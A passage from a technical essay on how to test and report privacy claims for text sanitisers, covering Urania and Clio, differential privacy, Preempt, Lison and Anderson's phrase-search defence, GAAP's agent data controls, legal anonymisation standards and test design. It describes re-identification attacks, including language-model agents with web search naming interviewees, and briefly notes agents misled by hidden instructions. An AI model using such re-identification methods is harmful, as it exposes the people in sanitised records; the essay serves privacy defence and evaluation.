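| Copy of Clio | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Urania, epsilon 50 | 65% | 100% | 58% | 71% |
| Urania, epsilon 25 | 48% | 51% | 35% | 15% |

The March version gave overall success rates instead. At an epsilon of 25, these ranged from 44% to 48%, slightly below the 50% the attacker would get by guessing from the patient's five known symptoms without Urania's output. At an epsilon of 50, the attack on the Qwen version succeeded 83% of the time, so differential privacy is not enough if the guarantee is too loose. Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both *CLIOPATRA* and Urania, which is a reason for somebody else to repeat the comparison.

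This protection makes Urania's summaries less informative. At their loosest setting, Liu and colleagues found that Urania's summaries included 72% of the topics found by their copy of Clio. At their strictest setting, the share was 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, when a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio filed the question under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

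A language model comparing the two systems' summaries chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely to notice the missing detail. The loosest setting in these tests had a total epsilon of about 17, which is stricter than the epsilon of 25 that stopped the attack. Blocking this attack may therefore not require giving up most of the topics.

Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately. If someone discusses her illness with a chatbot every week for a year, about 50 conversations could reveal it, and the guarantee for all of them together is much weaker than the guarantee for each one.

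## What kind of guarantee could a sanitiser have?

Urania has a proven limit on what its summaries can reveal about one conversation, even under attacks that nobody has tried. Clio has only test results. The difference matters because attacks give a lower bound on leakage, while proofs give an upper bound.

If an attacker names 9 of 100 patients, 9% is a lower bound on the sanitiser's leakage, because a better attacker might name more. A proof gives an upper bound by showing that no attacker within its assumptions can exceed some rate. A single failed attack gives neither bound. A run of failures gives an upper bound by the rule of three, but only for that same attack, while claim (c) covers every attack that the threat model allows.

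### Hiding in a group

One early formal guarantee for released data was Sweeney's *k*-anonymity. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least *k* − 1 others. A hospital can achieve this by making details vaguer (changing an age of 58 to 55–59, for example) and dropping records that still stand out. An attacker who knows a patient's age and home town then finds at least *k* candidates.

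But the attacker may learn something sensitive about a person without finding the right record. Suppose a 5-anonymous table includes a group of five women aged 55–59 from Port Averill, all with Parkinson's disease. Anyone who knows that Ruth Alder is in the table learns her diagnosis. If only three of the five have Parkinson's and the other two have tremors caused by alcohol, a colleague who knows that she doesn't drink can still work out her diagnosis. Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues described both weaknesses, uniform groups and background knowledge, in 2006.

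Two *k*-anonymous tables can also reveal more together than either does alone. If a second hospital puts Ruth Alder in a group of five with various illnesses, and Parkinson's is the only illness in both groups, an attacker with both tables can work out that she has it. Somebody also has to decide which fields count as quasi-identifiers. Experts had made the edX course records *k*-anonymous, but Aloni Cohen still named three of the students.

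### What no sanitiser can promise

*k*-anonymity fails in these examples because of what the attacker already knows. A better guarantee would hold whatever the attacker knows. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed one, under which nobody could learn anything about a person from a release that they couldn't have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no useful release can provide this guarantee against every attacker.

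Their example is about height. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a statistical agency publishes that average, the attacker can work out her height. In the general proof, the attacker's auxiliary information is like a locked box with somebody's secret inside, and the key is a fact that the release makes public. A release can't supply a key if readers learn nothing new from it, but for any useful release there is some auxiliary information that would let an attacker learn a secret.

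Therefore, no useful sanitiser can protect people against every possible piece of auxiliary information. A developer who makes claim (c) has to leave out some kinds of knowledge or harm.

The height example also suggests that a guarantee should leave out harms that don't depend on a person's own data. The published average reveals Gross's height whether or not the agency measured her, so deleting her record would not have helped. Differential privacy allows such harms and limits only the difference that a person's own data can make.

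### Differential privacy

Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr(*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

For instance, *x* might be a clinic's records and *x*′ the same records without Ruth Alder's. If ε and δ are both zero, every output is equally likely with or without her records, so the output can't depend on them. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ more. The δ is a small allowance for rare failures, and the calculations below set it to zero.

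Adding noise to the data can satisfy the definition. For example, a clinic asks its patients whether they have Parkinson's, and a program records the true answer with probability 75% and the opposite answer with probability 25%. A recorded "yes" is three times as likely from a patient who has the disease as from one who doesn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. Nobody can be sure about any one patient, but the clinic can still estimate how many have the disease. If 30% of the recorded answers are "yes", the true share of patients with Parkinson's is about (0.30 − 0.25)/0.50, or 10%.

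The definition also limits how well an attacker can guess whether Ruth Alder's record is in a dataset. Suppose the attacker starts from even odds and then sees an output *o*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her record is there is

Pr(*o* | in) / (Pr(*o* | in) + Pr(*o* | out)) ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

because Pr(*o* | in) is at most e^ε times Pr(*o* | out). The same argument works for other starting beliefs:

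| ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |
| 25 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

These limits hold even for an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited auxiliary information. The guarantee is strong at an ε of 1, but at an ε of 25 an attacker who started from even odds could in principle end up with one chance in 72 billion of being wrong.

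A similar limit applies to guessing a hidden value. Cummings and colleagues cite a proof that access to the output can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most e^ε. If an attacker must choose among 47 equally likely diseases, the chance of guessing correctly starts at 2.1% and can rise to at most 5.8% when ε is 1. In this example, the limit exceeds 100% once ε passes about 3.9, so it no longer restricts how often the attacker can guess correctly.

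The attack on Urania did slightly worse than guessing at an epsilon of 25, but succeeded 83% of the time against the Qwen version at 50. The formal limit is practically 100% in both cases, so nobody could have used it to predict which setting would resist the attack. The result at 25 shows only that this attack failed, and a better one might succeed.

The gap arises partly because the proof allows for an attacker who knows everything except one record, and real attackers know far less. Cummings and colleagues consider that attacker too strong to guide the choice of ε in many settings, so they prove limits for an attacker who knows only how the data are distributed in the population. This is a promising way to make a loose guarantee more informative, but the developer then has to defend an assumption about what attackers know.

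### Auditing a guarantee

People who audit differentially private systems use attacks to estimate ε from below. They run the procedure many times, sometimes with a chosen record and sometimes without it, and an attacker guesses which. Suppose the attacker answers "with" in a share *T* of the runs that include the record and a share *F* of those that don't. The definition requires *T* to be at most e^ε × *F*, so

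ε ≥ ln(*T*/*F*).

If *T* is 60% and *F* is 10%, ε is at least 1.8. With enough runs to exclude luck, a developer who had proved that ε was at most 1 would know that the proof or the code was wrong.

If the attacker does no better than chance, *T* equals *F*, and the audit shows only that ε is at least ln 1, which is zero. This is true of every procedure, including one that publishes all the records unchanged, so the result cannot show whether a procedure provides perfect privacy or none.

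The lower bound on ε also depends on which record is attacked. The attack that Aerni and colleagues ran on an image classifier detected the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time with 0.1% false alarms, which implies an ε of at least 6.9. The average detection rate of 4% implies only that ε is at least 3.7.

A small audit can also understate how bad a system is. If an attacker guesses correctly in all of 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it, the true rates of guessing that the record is present could still be 99.7% with it and 0.3% without it. The audit therefore supports a lower bound on epsilon of only about 5.8, even though the system might provide no privacy at all.

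### Encrypting what the detector finds

Researchers designed differential privacy for tables, and they have tried several ways of giving text a guarantee. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a sanitiser for questions that people send to a chatbot. A detector first labels the sensitive words and numbers. For details such as names and card numbers, where only the format matters for the chatbot's answer, the sanitiser encrypts the value into another of the same format, so the Social Security number 055-46-6168 might become 569-83-4469. The key stays on the user's device, and the sanitiser uses it to restore the real values in the answer.

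Preempt adds noise to ages, salaries and other numbers whose size matters. According to the longer 2025 version of Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' paper, a value *x* becomes *i* with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*x* − *i*|/2), so nearby values are more likely than distant ones. This satisfies metric differential privacy, a weaker version of the definition in which the distance between two values multiplies ε. If ε is 0.1 and an attacker starts out thinking two ages are equally likely, the attacker can become at most 52.5% sure which is right when the ages are 58 and 59, but up to 95% sure when they are 58 and 28. The noise therefore hides Ruth Alder's exact age, but an attacker may well be able to tell her generation.

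The main theorem about whole prompts concerns an attacker who tries to tell two sanitised prompts apart, whose advantage over guessing is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The printed limit on this advantage is e^(*l*ε) plus a negligible amount, where *l* is the largest difference between the noised numbers. Since e^(*l*ε) is never below 1, the theorem rules out nothing for those numbers. However, the guarantee for the noise itself implies an advantage of at most (e^(*l*ε) − 1)/(e^(*l*ε) + 1) for a single number.

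The theorem also does not cover details that the detector leaves unlabelled. In the proof, the attacker must choose two prompts that differ only in their labelled details. If one prompt mentions the only woman harbour pilot at Port Averill and the detector does not label that phrase, the other prompt must mention her too, so the theorem does not limit what the phrase reveals. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly place risks from context outside Preempt's scope.

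The main theorem also assumes a perfect detector. A second theorem allows for errors by assuming that the attacker sees whatever the detector missed. This is sensible, but someone still has to measure how much the detector misses. The team's own detector scored 1.00 for names in English, German and French, on 50 samples per language. Perfect detection in 50 samples is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8%. The guarantee for a whole prompt therefore depends on another measured zero, the detector's miss rate. Some detectors also do worse, such as Gemma 2, a small Google model that scored 0.64 for Social Security numbers in English.

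The encryption, as described, also replaces a name with the same false name every time a user mentions it. If a doctor asks about one patient for a year, the chatbot's operator could collect all the questions about that patient and combine the clues.

### Noise on every word

Some sanitisers don't rely on a detector and instead add noise to every word. One older method turns each word into an embedding, adds random noise, and outputs the word whose embedding is closest to the result. The guarantee covers one word at a time, and the epsilons add up over a document. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested such methods on posts from a mental-health forum, which averaged 305 words. At the loosest setting, an epsilon of 20 per word, the total for an average post was 6,098. These methods use metric differential privacy, so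 that total isn't directly comparable with the table above, but it is probably too large to limit what an attacker could learn.

The output also has exactly as many words as the original, so the noise does nothing to hide a text's length.

Meisenbacher and colleagues then used language models to undo the noise. Their attacker sanitises three similar texts, shows a model the before and after versions, and asks it to restore the target text. The restored texts were almost always closer in meaning to the originals than the noisy ones were. To see whether this helped to identify people, the team trained classifiers to recognise the author of a text, among 10 reviewers on Yelp or 28 employees of the energy company Enron. These are the shares of texts they attributed correctly when the older method used an epsilon of 10 per word:

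| Text | Yelp, trained on originals | Yelp, trained on processed texts | Enron, trained on originals | Enron, trained on processed texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 95.0% | – | 38.0% | – |
| With noise | 34.1% | 76.0% | 11.9% | 28.4% |
| Restored by GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 50.6% | 23.1% | 25.5% |

Restoring the Enron emails nearly doubled the success of the attacker trained on originals. Restoring the Yelp reviews made the stronger attacker much less successful, probably because GPT-4o mini replaced the reviewers' style with its own. The team suggests that users could run such a model themselves after adding noise, as extra protection.

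None of this violated the guarantee. Differential privacy holds under any processing of the output, so nothing an attacker does to a noisy text can push ε above its proven value. GPT-4o mini could use only information that the guarantee already allowed the text to reveal. Even without restoring the noisy reviews, the stronger Yelp attacker matched 76% of them to their authors, and that didn't violate the guarantee either.

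### Blocking phrase search

A guarantee can also cover a single kind of attack completely. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) considers an attacker who copies a phrase from a sanitised document and searches for it in the originals, which contain the names. A hospital employee could identify the patient in a clinic note this way, because many phrases of several words occur in only one document.

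Their program indexes every phrase of up to eight words in the original collection. It finds the phrases in a sanitised document that occur in fewer than *k* originals, and a language model rewords them until none are left. It also checks combinations of up to three phrases. This is *k*-anonymity for phrases. Because the index is complete, the program can check nearly every such phrase search instead of sampling a few.

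On 252 court judgments, the method removed 99.8% of the phrases and combinations that led back to a single original. When the same model reworded the text without being given a list of phrases, it left 60% of the single phrases in place. When the program checked only single phrases, it removed nearly all of them, but 43% of the links remained when combinations were counted.

Lison and Anderson then compared embeddings instead of words, and the correct original ranked first in the vast majority of cases. They had to delete about half the words in the judgments to prevent this. They argue that phrase search is the more pressing risk, since an attacker only needs to remember a few phrases, while comparing embeddings requires the full originals. That is reasonable for outsiders, but less so for the hospital employee, who may also have the originals.

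### Rules enforced in code

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that controls where data can go but does not change the wording. GAAP was designed for assistants that book flights or send emails for their users and that attackers can mislead with hidden instructions.

GAAP keeps private values in a database. The assistant's language model writes a plan that refers to these values by name, such as "date of birth", and a separate program carries out the plan. The program labels each private value, and anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label. Before sending data to an outside service, the program checks whether the user has allowed that service to receive every labelled item in the data, and asks the user if they have never decided.

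The program must also handle indirect leaks. It logs past disclosures, so if an airline once received a passport number, the airline's later replies carry the passport label unless someone has specified that those replies can't include the number. If the program blocks a step, the plan continues with a labelled error in place of the result, so an attacker can't learn anything by watching what happens next.

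The guarantee covers attackers who control everything the language model writes. Stanley and colleagues tested it with seven attacks on 20 tasks, and none succeeded. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected assistant, and five still did when a second model judged each step.

On its own, this zero would be weak evidence. There were at most 140 trials, which puts an upper bound of about 2% on the success rate even if they were independent. Some attacks also had little chance to work, including one that required a purchase with coupons, which only a tenth of the tasks involved. But the design already gives reasons, unrelated to these seven attacks, to expect every such attack to fail. The test checks whether some 6,200 lines of code follow the design, and one success would have exposed a mistake. Finding none makes a serious bug less likely but doesn't prove that the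 code is correct.

The guarantee does not cover private details that users type into their requests, or the timing and order of those requests. An attacker can still make the assistant do the wrong thing, as long as no protected data go to someone the user hasn't approved. GAAP also relies on human-written descriptions of each tool, which can be wrong about who will see the data or what the tool may return later.

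The protection also depends on the user's decisions. GAAP asked an average of 1.5 questions per task, and a user who tires of them may approve a disclosure without thinking. Once the user approves a recipient, GAAP does not limit what that recipient can infer. If Ruth Alder lets her assistant send her note to a research group, the researchers can still search for the only woman harbour pilot at Port Averill.

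### The cost of a guarantee

The main objection to formal methods is that they make text much less useful. Lison and Anderson tested a differentially private rewriter and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. Court judgments had a perplexity of 12.6 after ordinary rewriting. After private rewriting, they had a perplexity of 171 at an epsilon of 100 and 2,736 at an epsilon of 10, and neither is a strict privacy setting.

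Better rewriters might narrow this gap, but they can't remove the conflict between privacy and usefulness when someone releases a single document. Suppose a guarantee covers Ruth Alder's whole note at an epsilon of 1. For any output, the sanitiser must then be at least 37% as likely to produce it from any other patient's note as from hers. A researcher who reads the output can therefore learn very little about the patient, so there is little point in releasing it.

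Researchers also have not agreed on what a guarantee for text should protect. Cummings and colleagues distinguish between protecting a group, a person and a single event. In text, the unit might be a word, a message or everything a person has written. Ruth Alder may also appear in her husband's notes. The choice of unit greatly changes epsilon, since 0.5 per conversation adds up to 25 over 50 conversations.

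One response is to protect less of the text. Preempt covers only certain values, and GPT-4o's translations scored nearly as well with it as without it. Its noise reduces accuracy more. On a set of financial questions, the median answer was off by 40% at an epsilon of 0.1 and by 4% at an epsilon of 1. GAAP leaves the data accurate, but on two standard sets of tasks it made the assistant take 6.7 times as long and cost 2.9 times as much.

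Another option is to publish statistics instead of documents, as Urania does with its keyword counts. Noise that would make one note unreadable barely changes a total over thousands of notes. A company can use these statistics to learn what people ask a chatbot about, but they don't help a doctor who needs to read a particular case.

The objection about units is weaker, because attack tests also require choosing a unit of protection. A developer who scores only one person per document has made that choice, perhaps without noticing, whereas anyone who writes a formal definition has to state it.

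## What should a developer test and report before calling a sanitiser safe?

Doctors and researchers need readable notes, so a clinic will probably have to share text that no formal guarantee fully covers and rely on tests. The law partly determines how demanding those tests must be, and none of the main privacy laws requires zero risk.

### What the law asks

Safe Harbor is one of two ways hospitals can de-identify records under HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules. The hospital must remove or coarsen 18 listed kinds of information, and it must not know that what remains could identify a patient. The list includes places smaller than a state and any other unique characteristic. The masker left Port Averill in Ruth Alder's note, along with the remark that she is the only woman in the job there. Safe Harbor would require removing the place name and probably the remark.

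The alternative is expert determination, in which a statistical expert concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. The rules don't give a number for "very small".

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Under its Recital 26, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. Each attempt in Tianshi Li's attack on the Anthropic interviews cost only cents and took only minutes, so a developer could hardly dismiss the attack as too slow or expensive.

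In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB, a case about an EU agency that had sent people's comments to a consultancy with codes in place of names. According to Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), such data may not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically re-identify the people in it. The same sanitised note could then be anonymous to a chatbot company but not to Ruth Alder's colleagues.

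The European Commission has proposed writing this recipient-by-recipient test into the GDPR, but national governments seem unenthusiastic. The compromise text they were discussing in May 2026 deletes the change, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The proposal was still before the Council of the EU that June.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has a more practical standard, the motivated intruder test. Its 2025 guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is now under review, describes an intruder who is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. The guidance lists generative AI chatbots among the likely tools, and journalists, stalkers and estranged partners among the possible intruders. A lucky guess doesn't count as identification.

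These standards are looser than a demand for zero risk, but they cover attacks that nobody has tried. If a clinic tests only attacks by strangers and measures a success rate of zero, its records may still fail the intruder test, because an estranged husband who knows when his wife saw the doctor could recognise hers. The test that researchers ran on the Anthropic interviews also left out a possible attack, since their search agents did not question anybody's neighbours.

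### An intruder test as a program

Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, turned the test into written instructions for a language model. Their gateway, published in 2026, reads a user's question before it reaches an outside chatbot. The instructions define personal data according to the GDPR and trade secrets according to German law. For each sensitive detail, the model tries four steps in order:

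1. Delete the detail if the question doesn't need it.
2. Replace it with an invented equivalent, such as a different project name.
3. Replace it with a broader term, so that "University of Oxford" becomes "a leading UK university".
4. Blank it out.

The model then rereads the whole text for combinations of details that could still identify someone. At least five people or organisations should fit the remaining text. The model estimates how many do from what it learned in training, without counting or searching.

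The researchers compared the gateway with Presidio on 127 prompts:

| Sensitive information | Neutralised by the gateway | Neutralised by Presidio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct personal identifiers | 100% | 52.6% |
| Trade secrets stated outright | 97.6% | 28.8% |
| Trade secrets revealed by context | 89.9% | 3.1% |

On the 27 hardest prompts, the gateway neutralised 81.6% of the personal data. All the failures came from prompts in which people described their careers at length to get advice. In one case, two reviewers disagreed about whether the description of a PhD student in Germany working on industrial cybersecurity fitted one person or more than five, which a web search might have settled.

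The protection made some questions useless. One user asked about an error code in a photo program. The gateway changed the program's name but kept the code, which had no meaning in any other program, so the chatbot gave generic advice. Human reviewers found severe losses of this kind in 18% of answers, compared with 22% for Presidio.

The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to sanitise the prompts and to judge what remained. People checked its judgements, but nobody attacked the gateway's output. Gemini also stood in for a model on the user's own computer, because the smaller local models they tried couldn't do the job, but sending a secret to Gemini for sanitising discloses it to Google.

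The comparison also makes the gateway look better than it should, because the researchers ran Presidio with its default settings, which don't detect trade secrets. A rewriter with a one-line instruction to hide them would have been a fairer baseline.

### How weak tests hide leaks

In 2024, Aerni and colleagues found three faults in the tests behind privacy defences: averaging over all records, using attacks that are weak or take no account of the defence, and comparing the defence with weak alternatives. They studied image classifiers and attacks that detect which images a model trained on. They retested five defences, fixing each fault in turn.

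To measure the risk to the most exposed records, the researchers planted 500 unusual images in the data, such as pictures with the wrong label, and recorded how often the attack detected them. With false alarms held to 0.1%, the detection rate for planted images was between 2 and more than 50 times the rate for ordinary ones. The planted images also changed how the five defences ranked. One defence, whose final model learned only from synthetic images, had looked among the most private, but the attack detected 72% of its planted images, the second-worst result.

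They also adapted the attacks. A defence called HAMP scrambles the confidence scores that a model attaches to its answers. The standard attack, which uses those scores, detected only 2.1% of ordinary training images. An attack that used only the model's answers detected nearly three times as many.

For a fair comparison, they trained a model with differential privacy and added so little noise that it was about as accurate as the other defences. Its epsilon was above 100 million, which is too high to guarantee any privacy in practice. Even so, every other defence of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Earlier papers had compared their defences with differentially private models that were much less accurate, which made the extra leakage look like a reasonable trade-off for accuracy.

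Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found the second fault again in attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition model. They made two simple changes to the usual attack, giving it a different objective and letting it take steps ten times as large. Across the models they tested on one set of faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. These are some of the results:

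| Model | Faces recovered, usual attack | Faces recovered, best adapted attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The usual attack recovered 82.3% of the faces from the undefended model but only 10.5% against NegLS. NegLS weakens the signals that the attack follows, and an attacker who followed them differently could still recover most of the faces. A tester could reasonably have trusted the 10.5% figure, because the same attack had worked on the undefended model.

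The recognition rate also depended on the judge. For one model, the usual judge recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while a judge trained to rely on more visible features recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as ground truth.

None of these percentages applies to text, but a sanitiser's developer can make every one of the same mistakes.

### Designing a test that can fail

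A developer should first test the attack on control text, where it ought to succeed. For a clinic note, the best control is the original with only the name and contact details removed, because any attacker can read a name left in the text. If the attack rarely identifies patients from the control, its failure on the sanitised notes is weak evidence that they are safe. This check would have exposed the attackers in *AgentDoxx* that named nobody because their instructions prohibited it.

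The attacking team also needs to know the defence, so it should have the sanitiser itself, or at least its instructions and some examples of text before and after sanitising. The team then needs time to change an attack that fails, because an attack can pass the control and still be badly suited to the defence, as the usual attack was to NegLS.

Somebody outside the development team should keep a few attacks secret until the sanitiser is final. Otherwise the developer may unintentionally build a sanitiser that blocks the tested attacks but few others. Krčo and colleagues warn that tools can overfit in this way to a benchmark's fixed list of identifiers. The ICO suggests hiring outside testers, who may know of data sources and techniques that the organisation has overlooked. If a secret attack succeeds and the developer fixes the leak, the next version needs to be tested with a new secret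 attack.

Testing with web search catches leaks that depend on a newspaper profile or a staff page. But an agent that searches for details from a real patient's note discloses them to a search company, and often to a model provider too. A clinic could ask some patients for permission, or use synthetic notes built on public facts about real people, as *AgentDoxx* did with interviews.

A random sample of records will contain few patients like Ruth Alder, and even a sample of the most exposed records may understate the risk to the worst case. When Aerni and colleagues tested only the 500 most exposed images in their dataset, the attack detected 63% of them, compared with 99.9% for the single most exposed image. Planted records came much closer to that worst case. A clinic can plant records by writing notes about people whose jobs or accidents make them easy to find, then checking that the sanitiser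 hides them.

The developer needs to test the judge on attacks already known to have succeeded, including those that identify someone by description rather than by name. Judges of usefulness need checking too. Grötzner and Tippe found that a model's agreement with a human about lost information changed when they reversed the order of the two answers, so they had people make those judgements.

A developer should report how useful the sanitised text is, because a sanitiser that returns a blank page has an attack success rate of zero. The developer can measure usefulness by asking the intended readers to do their normal work with the sanitised text.

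Finally, the result needs a date and a plan for retesting. The ICO recommends a new assessment when new attacks or datasets appear, new people get access, or the data are used for a new purpose. In its example, a public authority releases the same kind of statistics each year about the people in one of its programmes. After three years it stops, because fewer people are taking part and press coverage has made them easier to identify.

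### How AURA's test measures up

Li and colleagues tested AURA, their rewriter for interviews, more thoroughly than most developers do. Their evaluation still misses some of these checks:

| Check | What Li and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Control | Gave no results for the unsanitised interviews, but tested weaker sanitisers |
| Attacker knows the defence | No, each attacker received only its instructions and the rewritten interview |
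| Attacks kept from the developer | Partly, with some new models but the same instructions |
| Web search | Yes, for all three attackers |
| Most exposed records | Yes, 53 interviews that an earlier attack had matched to a person or small group |
| Judge | Experts reviewed the reference answers, but no interviewee confirmed one |
| Usefulness | Measured, with some human checks |
| Retesting | Repeated attacks on 17 interviews per attacker, up to about three months apart |

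The results from weaker sanitisers make up for much of the missing control. Gemini-3-Flash identified 27 of the 53 speakers after Presidio had masked the interviews. It identified none after either of two versions of AURA had rewritten them, so Gemini's weakness as an attacker can't by itself explain those zeros.

A bigger weakness is that AURA's first step, a web search for details that could identify the speaker, uses the same instructions as the attackers in the final test. This gave AURA unusually good information about what the attackers would look for. For the versions built on Qwen models, the researchers did at least use a model from a different company for this search.

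Most of AURA's protection comes from searching for details specific to each speaker. When it used only a fixed list of eight attributes, it did about as badly as an earlier language-model rewriter, and attackers identified about 11 speakers on average against each. When AURA also searched for speaker-specific details, no attacker identified more than seven.

To measure usefulness, Li and colleagues listed facts about each speaker and facts about how that person used AI. They paired the two kinds, making 4,758 pairs, and counted a pair as preserved if a model could recover both facts from the rewritten text:

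| Sanitiser | Speakers identified, range over three attackers | Pairs of facts preserved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Presidio | 26–40 of 53 | 96% |
| Earlier rewriter | 10–12 of 53 | 66% |
| AURA, adapted to each speaker | 0–7 of 53 | 69–76% |
| Word-by-word noise, epsilon 10 | 0 of 53 | 0% |

The sanitiser in the last row is the best in the study if judged only by attack success rate. All three attackers failed completely, but readers couldn't learn anything from the text either.

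Li and colleagues also calculate the uncertainty properly, giving a 95% interval of 0 to 6.7% for zero successes in 53 attacks. The upper limit is slightly higher than the 5.5% bound because the interval is two-sided. They warn against the bootstrap, a common alternative that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results. If all 53 attacks fail, every new sample contains only failures, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

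Attack results also vary between runs. When Gemini attacked the same 17 rewritten interviews twice on one day, the outcome changed for two of them, so a single run can produce a zero that a second run would not. Attacks in April or May and again in July disagreed about as often as attacks on the same day. This is weak evidence that new web pages made little difference, but the researchers used the same models both times, so it doesn't show whether newer models would change the results.

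### Rewriting "0% attack success"

Suppose a company advertises its sanitiser for clinic notes with the words "0% attack success". After a better test, it might be able to write this instead (the numbers are invented):

> In November 2026 we attacked 100 sanitised notes once each. Each note came from a different patient who had a rare job or local press coverage and had agreed to the test. The attacker was Model X with web search and a full description of our sanitiser. An outside team designed the attack and kept it from us until the sanitiser was final. We counted an attack as successful if it gave a name, link or description that led a reviewer to the right patient. We counted no successes, but allowing for any the reviewer may have missed, this attacker could still identify up to 3.4% of such patients. When we removed only names and contact details, the same attack identified 64 of the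 100. Doctors could answer 81% of their usual questions from the sanitised notes. We have not tested attackers who know a patient personally. We will repeat the test by May 2027, or sooner if a much stronger model appears.

The usual upper bound on the success rate after 100 failed attacks is 3.0%. It rises to 3.4% because the judge might still miss some successes, even though it recognised all 20 known ones in its own test. The 3.4% bound holds with about 90% confidence.

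If a clinic plans to release notes on 2,000 similarly exposed patients, that number means this attacker could identify as many as 68 of them. An expert working under HIPAA would then have to decide whether that risk is "very small", whereas reporting "0% attack success" makes the question seem already settled.

The longer version also lets critics check the claim. Another team could repeat the attack with a newer model, or argue that 100 notes are too few. If the control had identified only 3 patients instead of 64, readers could see that the attack was too weak for its failure to be good evidence of safety.

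### What a zero is good for

Attack tests work well for comparing sanitisers, as long as every sanitiser is tested on the same texts and against attackers that have adapted to it. Gemini made 27 identifications after Presidio and none after AURA, a difference far too large to be luck. But chance could explain a small difference, such as the one between two versions of AURA, where Gemini made no identifications after one and two after the other. If the two versions were equally good, both identifications would still fall on that second version about a quarter of the time.

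Developers can also use these tests to catch mistakes when a sanitiser changes, by running the same attacks on the same set of notes for every new version. If an update makes 5% of notes identifiable, a test on 53 notes has a 93% chance of finding the problem, assuming the attack works on every affected note. If the update makes only 1% identifiable, the test will miss the problem more often than not. Since attackers can get different results on the same text, the developer should run each attack several times.

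A zero success rate can also show that a known attack no longer works on particular records. After rewriting Ruth Alder's note, the clinic can repeat the search that led to her newspaper profile and confirm that it no longer leads there. Developers can test later sanitisers against each published attack in the same way, and a tool that fails one of these tests leaks information even if its average score is good.
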